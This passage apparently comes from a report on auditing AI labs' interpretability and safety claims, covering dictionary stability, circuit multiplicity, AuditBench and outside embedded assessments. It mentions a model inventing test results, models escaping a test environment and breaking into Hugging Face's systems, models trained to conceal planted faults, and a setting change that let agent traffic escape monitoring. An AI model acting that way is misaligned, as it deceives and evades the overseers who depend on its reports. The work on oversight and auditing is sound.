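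This is reassuring for common, broad features but less so for rare ones, because the unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones. A feature for deliberate deception would probably also be rare in ordinary training text.

More training data helps, but the usual scores don't show it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. In one set-up, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and the scores for feature descriptions showed no consistent trend. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even with much longer training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent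 by 10 billion tokens.

Changing the training method can also help. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. On a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this raised the share of surviving features common to three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But around 90 percent of the features died, and the researchers suspect that most of the benefit came from having a smaller dictionary.

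A lab could train five dictionaries with different random seeds and report how many contain the feature behind its claim. If a feature found in one dictionary had a 50 percent chance of reappearing in each of the other four, it would appear in all of them only about 6 percent of the time.

### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

Good scores on standard tests are not enough to support a lab's claim about its dictionary, because a dictionary can score well even when the model it was trained on has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on models whose weights were random numbers. In many settings, these dictionaries had description and reconstruction scores similar to those of dictionaries from trained models.

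*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the dictionaries explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three of the four architectures recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

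They then turned to real activations and compared ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder directions, and a third let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The headline scores were close:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
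| Single features detect known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact leaves others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are weaker evidence against dictionaries than they first appear, because the third baseline could rotate each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With completely fixed decoder directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of dictionaries in general, and they did not test transcoders. But a lab can't cite a description score of 0.90 as proof that its features are real if a largely random dictionary gets 0.87.

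Stability across seeds is a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the feature descriptions could still score well.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The worry with circuits is that a second analysis could find a different one that explains the behaviour just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

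Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured what this does to a written conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to disable a component and how to score the result, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. The chance that two analyses give different statements is

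$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that led to statement $c$. The result was 73.2 percent. The most common statement placed the behaviour in many components in early layers, and the second most common placed it in a few components in late layers.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, so a careful analyst would have discarded them. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement fell to 27.1 percent. That is still high for evidence in a safety case, although it comes from one small model and one task.

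Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a more comforting conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the performance. The tests could also detect real differences, since they distinguished two rules in small models the researchers had trained to use both.

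Mahale replies that this can't explain the GPT-2 results, because those circuits agreed barely more often than chance on which examples they got right. Both findings could be correct, because Makou and colleagues changed the text and kept the discovery method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. An auditor who finds a different circuit should therefore test both circuits on the same new prompts before accusing the lab of an error. The test should keep only the connections in each circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, a common shortcut, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Makou and colleagues' experiments.

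Neither study used transcoder features, so their numbers don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. The same is true of the numbers in Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, which follows up a demonstration in which Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a Qwen model and changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each of several similar questions in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Copying in the neurons' values from a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is, made the model favour the wrong answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the change.

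These results weaken some claims more than others. If removing a direction changes what the model does on new prompts, and removing comparable directions doesn't, then that direction matters even if another dictionary would have divided it differently. A claim to have found the only mechanism for a behaviour is much harder to defend. A claim that the model lacks a feature is the hardest to defend, because the model may have the feature even though this dictionary didn't learn it.

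### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Sound evidence is of little use if the auditor doesn't rely on it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested whether an auditor did so by giving it evidence from the wrong case. The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. It wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from laws and policy documents, with different evidence each time, for a total of 600. Each report had to identify the main issues, cite evidence and state the auditor's uncertainty.

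Some evidence packages contained only notes on the text. Others contained records of how another model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, including labelled dictionary features and the words its middle layers favoured. In the most important condition, these records came from a different passage but had the same format, and Yoo didn't tell the auditor about the swap.

Human reviewers wrote reference answers before they saw any reports, then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. A lower score is better for misuse of evidence.

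| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal records | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal records from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the wrong records almost as often as the right ones (9.65 citations per report versus 10.13). It used 95.9 percent of the dictionary entries it was given from the wrong case. In 39 of the 60 swapped reports, the auditor reached largely correct conclusions despite severely misusing the evidence, and it warned that the evidence was weak in only 3 of those 39. It had probably worked out the answer from the passage and then cited the internal evidence without relying on it. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions made sense would have approved these reports.

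Yoo also ran a causal experiment on Gemma, but the results supported much less than the feature labels suggested. Yoo found an effect at only two layers, for one of two kinds of question, and the effect disappeared with a different prompt wording.

The misuse score of 5.00 is not very informative, because citing another case's records is misuse by definition. The citation counts are better evidence. The task may have encouraged decorative citations, because anyone can understand a policy passage without looking inside a model. An auditor of a claim about deception would have no such passage to rely on. Yoo did not test human auditors or stronger models, and both might do better.

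Auditors can run the same test on themselves. A colleague replaces some of the feature lists with lists from other transcripts and doesn't say which. If the auditor reaches the same conclusions with the same confidence, the internal evidence contributed nothing. Keeping the transcript next to the feature lists also makes sense, because the combined package had the best usefulness score. But that package held about seven times as many items as the notes alone, so the improvement may have had another cause.

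### Good tools and unsuccessful investigators

AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, shows a related problem. Tools that looked good when tested alone often failed to help an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with quick standalone checks of whether the output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour, then gave the investigator each of 12 tools in turn. The white-box tools were dictionaries, two kinds of steering, a readout of the words favoured by a middle layer, and a model that answers questions about activations. They did less well than the best black-box tools.

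In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. Other tools distracted it. Given summaries from Petri, an automated tester, it questioned the model about a third as often. With the summaries, it detected excessive deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60). It also misread clear evidence, reporting flattery when the summaries for one model described enthusiasm that grew during each conversation.

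When a lab demonstrates a tool on a known case, it shows only that someone who already knows the answer can find the evidence. Testing whether the tool works in an audit requires having an auditor use it.

### A protocol for testing a claim

The following steps check the claim that Claude Mythos 5.1 knew it was inventing test results. They assume the auditor can read and change activations in the right snapshot.

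1. Fix the prediction beforehand. The auditor might predict that the lab's detector will separate invented test notes from honest ones with an AUC of at least 0.8, and write down which result would count against the claim. Mahale published a timestamped plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome. For a circuit, the plan should also list the settings a competent analyst could defend, so that the report can state what share of them supports the claim.

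2. Use prompts the lab did not choose. These should include other programming tasks and sessions in which the model really ran the tests, some of which should fail. Yavuz found that a group of neurons chosen on one question usually worked on rephrasings of it but had much weaker effects on other questions. The auditor should save some prompts for a single final test.

3. Compare with random features of equal size. They should fire about as often and as strongly as the feature in question. If that feature has a larger effect than all of 99 random ones, the probability of such a result by luck is 1 in 100. This comparison is necessary but not sufficient. In one of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, and random neurons had no effect. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals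 also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and apparently nothing about the particular city. So the auditor should also swap in the feature's values from unrelated sessions.

4. Ablate as well as amplify. Amplifying a feature for invention may make the model invent results, which shows that the feature can cause the behaviour. Removing it tests whether the model needed it in this case. A failed ablation is weaker evidence than it seems, because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing part. The auditor can remove several related features together before concluding that none of them matters.

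5. Repeat with a second dictionary and with a plain linear probe. The second dictionary should have a different seed. The probe calculates a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the raw activation $x$, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ fitted to labelled examples. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large study in which probes built on dictionaries had no consistent advantage over good probes on raw activations. If the probe separates invented notes from honest ones and the dictionary doesn't, the dictionary has probably missed something. If only the lab's dictionary separates them, the auditor should suspect a lucky choice of feature.

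6. Include a planted behaviour. Someone else trains copies of the model to hide a known fault, and the auditor searches them with the same tools and time limit without knowing which copies have one. The share of faults that the auditor fails to find is the miss rate. Some copies should have no planted fault, so that the auditor can count false alarms too.

The last step matters most for a claim that the lab looked and found nothing.

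### How much an empty search is worth

Suppose a method finds 60 percent of planted behaviours and never raises a false alarm, and that the auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden problem. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the problem and the search would find 60 of them. That leaves 940 models with an empty search, 40 of which still have the problem:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.1 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.04}{0.94} \approx 4.3\%$$

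The search has cut the risk by more than half, which is useful but far from proof of absence. AuditBench gives an idea of how much the answer depends on the kind of problem:

| AuditBench result used as the detection rate | Rate | A 10% prior falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool on the easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool on all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Average tool on the hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

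These rates probably overstate how well the tools would work in a real audit. The investigator made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any one of them was right, while a real auditor can't accuse a lab of ten different faults. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a problem in a model that has none. If the 60 percent method had a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, a model would still have a 5.3 percent chance of a problem after a search that found nothing, and only a 25 percent chance after an alarm.

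Testing only a few models with planted faults also gives a very rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding 6 of 10 faults is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, so the remaining risk could be as high as 7.6 percent or as low as 1.3 percent.

The hardest question is whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, because a short round of extra training on one topic tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually over the whole of training could be more spread out. The investigator of a planted behaviour also knows there is something to find.

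But planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and a model with a natural fault may have had no such training. Many natural faults show up in ordinary use, as Claude's habit of answering English questions in other languages did. However, a capable model that was really trying to hide something might do it better than any of the AuditBench models.

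Nobody knows which of these effects is larger for a frontier model. In AuditBench, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The two kinds differed in both how the fault was planted and how the model was trained not to confess it. An auditor should therefore plant and conceal faults in several ways and report the detection rate for each. If a lab reports only one rate, readers will naturally assume it comes from the easy kind.

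## Agreeing the terms of access and reporting the result

An auditor can measure a detector's miss rate and then find that the contract forbids publishing it. The two sides usually agree on such limits before the auditor opens any files, so the auditor needs to know in advance which terms matter.

The best public example is OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company on its systems for an agreed period. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Apollo Research and Transluce have published many of their terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of all four projects.

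### The promise of employee-level access

Two short visits came before these agreements. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it escaped monitoring, a flaw that would have been hard to discover through an API. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to fill gaps in their drafts. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they couldn't query the model involved.

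Both companies then promised much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed Anthropic to hosting a review team and giving it "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September.

OpenAI's pilots don't provide that. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.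 Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, says the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

It is unclear how much of Amodei's arrangement is in place. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which NPR reports worried many people in the field. But METR's work on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 relied on an API and information the company supplied, which is much less access than a desk and a laptop would provide. Anthropic has promised more access than OpenAI, but OpenAI's assessors have told the public more about the access they received.

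An outsider with the same access as a lab's risk assessors might still be unable to check an interpretability claim. If the assessors only read summaries from the interpretability team, the outsider would see only those summaries too. The outsider should ask for the same access as the people who produced the evidence.

### What the four assessors agreed to

| Assessor | Question | Size of the project | Access |
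|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control? | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
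| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run? | One training run in the first phase | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |

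METR has the most freedom because it can set its own priorities within the chosen run and change direction as it learns. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to have METR test its monitors in a second project. Transluce will mainly examine OpenAI's tests, so a good result would mean the tests are sound but wouldn't necessarily mean the models are.

A fixed assessment period is easier to staff and budget for, but it discourages assessors from following up an unexpected result that appears in the last week. This is especially awkward for exploratory interpretability work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with public reports at least quarterly.

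**Staff and payment.** OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a lab could also use them to keep out a known critic. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

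**Tools.** Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on the available models. An auditor of an interpretability claim should get similar permission in a detailed written agreement that lists the permitted operations. With only the lab's own dictionary and detector, the auditor could do no more than recompute the lab's results.

**Redaction.** OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research has similar terms, but under them OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Redactions can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Transluce and Apollo may both say publicly how the redactions affected their work.

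Labs had this kind of control before the pilots. METR first wrote a private report for each company participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

Two other restrictions matter more for interpretability. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its access includes at least one such model. For evidence like Anthropic's on invented test results, it isn't obvious whether an early snapshot of a model that the company later released would count as "internal-only", so the contract should specify this.

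Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentions that the lab tried three dictionaries and reported the best one, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the other two to publish that. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

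**Disputes.** Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and provides independent oversight. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body outside the company's management can compare it with the redacted version.

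**Refused requests.** OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because a refusal can itself be evidence. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden problem before the request, $r_1$ the chance that the lab refuses if there is a problem, and $r_0$ the chance that it refuses if there isn't. After a refusal, the probability of a problem is

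$$\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}$$

With invented values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the probability rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. If the lab refuses every request of that kind for security reasons, $r_1$ and $r_0$ are equal and the refusal is no evidence. The report should therefore include the lab's reason for each refusal and, if possible, whether the lab has granted the same request to anyone else.

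### Goodfire: an audit or a service?

Goodfire is the only assessor that OpenAI brought in specifically for interpretability. Its researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make its models safer, and that Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on.

OpenAI lists this project alongside the other three assessments. There is a case for this because Goodfire is a separate company with its own methods, it will see activations that outsiders almost never see, and it plans to publish something. A problem it finds during training is also much easier to fix than one an auditor finds after release.

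Mowshowitz, however, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire sells the platform it will be using. A customer who wants help with a training run normally chooses the problems and receives the results, but an auditor must be free to choose the problems and report the results to others. In its description of the project, OpenAI doesn't name any safety claim that Goodfire will confirm or reject.

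The project can both help a lab and check its work, but if Goodfire helps OpenAI repair a training run and later reports that the run is sound, it will be judging its own repair. Another organisation should do the later check.

Goodfire's financial ties complicate matters further. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand what had caused the company's security breaches. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may hope for another offer, from OpenAI or someone else, and a harsh public report on a possible buyer would not help its chances.

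Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, also invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Its interest as an investor would push Goodfire the other way, toward finding fault with OpenAI. The two pressures don't necessarily cancel out, since either could be stronger on a particular finding. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that either tie has affected Goodfire's work.

On the information available, Goodfire's project is mainly a service with a promise of some publication. The most useful facts to know would be the price, if any, and whether Goodfire may publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes.

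In its description, OpenAI does not commit to releasing a dictionary, transcoder, set of feature values or attribution graph, so outsiders will probably be able to read about the results but not load any artifacts from them. Goodfire could partly make up for this by running the same analysis on an open model and releasing the resulting files. It did something similar with its public viewer for Ai2's preference data.

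### Apollo Research's claims and the December dispute

Apollo Research wants embedded assessments to revolve around the developer's own safety claims. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify each claim and publish the result. A day later, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. In plain terms, they are:

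1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests do not bring out any tendency to subvert.
3. No model has attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would notice the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI adopted versions of these four as the subject of Apollo's assessment. They also fit OpenAI's definition of a safety claim, which *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises as a specific assertion that evidence can test. Such a claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Many interpretability claims in system cards would need to be much more precise to meet that definition.

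An assessor who organises the work by claims can still give a verdict on each claim, and say how confident they are, when the evidence is secret. But a lab rarely makes claims about things it hasn't thought of, so this approach can miss them. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with employees help to find such blind spots, and METR's freedom to search within a training run helps in a similar way.

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while discussions continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking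 Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements and quotes a memo in which Nightingale argues that the access is less than OpenAI announced in November and not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's scope. The talks were still under way on 5 December.

The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Chen speaks of "initial" access, so he may accept Meinke's description of the starting point and object to calling it the full scope. But OpenAI's November description was also about the first stage of Apollo's work, and it mentioned public and unreleased models, in the plural, as well as checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. This supports Apollo's view that the scope shrank. The description did say "selected" models without naming them, though, which gave OpenAI a lot of discretion over which models to include.

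The narrower scope would affect the four claims differently. With one part of one training run, Apollo could examine whether that part rewarded subversion, and perhaps test the resulting checkpoint. It could say very little about whether any model had attempted subversion in internal use, because that claim depends on records from the company's daily work, nearly all of which the search would leave out.

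Apollo may have had reservations about the pilot before the dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo took part anyway, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, the public might have learned about the narrower scope only from the final report, or not at all. It would have been better still to attach a list of the models, checkpoints, datasets and logs to the contract, so that both sides could refer to it when they disagreed.

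### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

AEF-1 is a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, published it in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The standard requires, among other things, that the company that makes the system not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator disclose possible conflicts of interest. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. METR used the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce plans to use it to document its OpenAI pilot.

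For example, SecureBio, a Forum member that assesses biological risks, tests pre-release snapshots that are as close as possible to the version the developer will deploy. This is sensible for measuring dangerous abilities, but an auditor of an interpretability claim may instead need the older snapshot on which the lab collected its evidence.

Bak-Coleman (2026) sharply criticises the AEF-1 standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist covers only evaluation staff who also currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who left recently, former consultants and people with a job offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. The standard also bars only the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, so a competitor could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed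 the competitor's stake. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could still carry out the assessment.

The problem with job offers has already come up in practice. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's November assessment of the company, and METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR also disclosed the talks in the same document, which the question didn't require, so readers could judge for themselves.

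Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the promise of future access. Transluce faces this problem because it and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still to settle, so it will be writing its first report while negotiating the next assessment. The lab could address this by committing to the later assessment before it sees the earlier report. A cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the lab would reduce the problem of job offers, but wouldn't help with promised access.

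The Forum asks for considerably more in its open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable work. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. They should also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding even if their report is unflattering. The redaction process should have a time limit and protect only a few critical interests.

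Transluce's pilot does not meet these conditions, because Transluce has less access than an employee and can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce chairs the Forum, so accepting such terms is a little awkward, but it disclosed them before starting work. Goodfire's project would probably fail the condition about other business if OpenAI pays for Goodfire's platform.

### Reporting a result when the evidence is secret

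Some redactions are hard to avoid. A lab may want to hide its feature labels as well as raw activations, because the labels might reveal how it trains the model. An outsider who can't see either has to judge the result from what the assessor is allowed to say.

*Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, recommends that reports cover six kinds of information: who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the resources and access available, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed it. OpenAI has written that the most useful reports also state the claim the test was designed to check and the evidence that the result is valid. A report on an interpretability claim also needs to specify the snapshot, dictionary and grade of checking, because the same words can refer to different ones.

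The table shows how an assessor might report on the claim that Mythos 5.1 knew it was inventing test results. All the results in the table are made up.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, and what would have counted against it | The model represents its test results as invented when it invents them. An AUC below 0.8 would have counted against this. |
| The exact files | Hashes of the snapshot, dictionary and detector. The snapshot is older than the released model. |
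| What the assessor did | Trained a new detector and ran it on 400 sessions that the lab had not seen. |
| The result, with comparisons | AUC of 0.84, against 0.63 for a detector that reads only the text and 0.52 for random features. |
| How often the method fails | Found 6 of 10 planted faults and raised 1 false alarm on 10 clean models. |
| Refused requests | Asked to steer the model. The lab refused on security grounds, so the assessor could not test whether the state causes the behaviour. |
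| Redactions | The lab removed the layer number and 30 feature descriptions. The AUC does not depend on them. |
| Who has the full version | The lab's oversight committee. The assessor has published the hash of the full report. |
| Money and jobs | No payment. One team member consulted for the lab two years ago. |

The table shows that the claim passed an independent test, that the detector detected something beyond the text, and that nobody tested causation. None of its entries reveals weights, activations or much about the model's design, so a lab would need an unusually good reason to redact them.

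The entry on redactions has to distinguish details needed only to repeat the study, such as a layer number, from evidence needed to judge the result, such as the comparison with random features, without which readers couldn't tell whether 0.84 was impressive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators indicate whether a redaction is material to the report's conclusions. For an interpretability claim, it makes sense to do this separately for each conclusion, since the same missing number might be essential to one and irrelevant to another.

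A court, regulator or second assessor who later obtains the unredacted report can use its hash to confirm that nobody has altered it since publication. A second assessor could also read the redacted passages under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether they agree with the conclusions. This would be a much weaker check than a new experiment, but it would catch cases where the first assessor had misread the evidence or overstated what it showed.

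When a lab insists on removing the result itself, the assessor should publish no verdict on the claim, even a favourable one. They should state that they tested the claim and that the lab did not allow them to report what they found.

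## Who could require shared formats and access

The assessors in the OpenAI pilots have only the access they could negotiate. A law or code could strengthen their position and require labs to keep interpretability evidence in files that others can load. So far, European and American rules improve access a little and do almost nothing to require such files.

### What current rules ask for

The most specific wording is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which offers developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise "adequate access" for the teams that test a model for severe risks. This includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's activations, gradients, output scores and written reasoning. For most risks, the teams should also have at least 20 business days for testing. Independent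 external evaluators get the same terms, but a developer doesn't have to use external evaluators if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

The Code mentions model internals. An evaluator with access to activations could check a feature label or a detector's error rate. But the Code's list doesn't mention changing activations, which an evaluator would need to do to test a causal claim.

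Whether the Code requires access for interpretability evaluations depends largely on how "as appropriate" is read. An evaluator could point to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), which includes mechanistic interpretability among the evaluations it sorts by level of access. A developer could reply that the Code's own examples of evaluation methods, such as question sets and red-teaming, don't include interpretability. The developer decides first, but it has to describe the access it gave in a report to the EU's AI Office, which could object.

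Under the Code, evaluators who study a model after its release get free access to the strongest version on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, but they aren't guaranteed access to activations. The Code gives their right to publish stronger protection than the OpenAI pilots do, because a developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

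The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a lab signs the Code, which is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission itself has been able to request access to models since 2 August 2026.

The White House Accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, is much vaguer. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

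None of the published deadlines covers model internals, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has no access to model activations. The commitments are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making them binding.

#### Illinois and the other states

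Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that build the largest models and have over $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Developers that fail to do so face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

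The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer can require on-site review and restrict notes and copies. The audit section mentions model weights only as something to secure and doesn't mention activations. "Materials" most naturally means documents and perhaps files, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on running the model.

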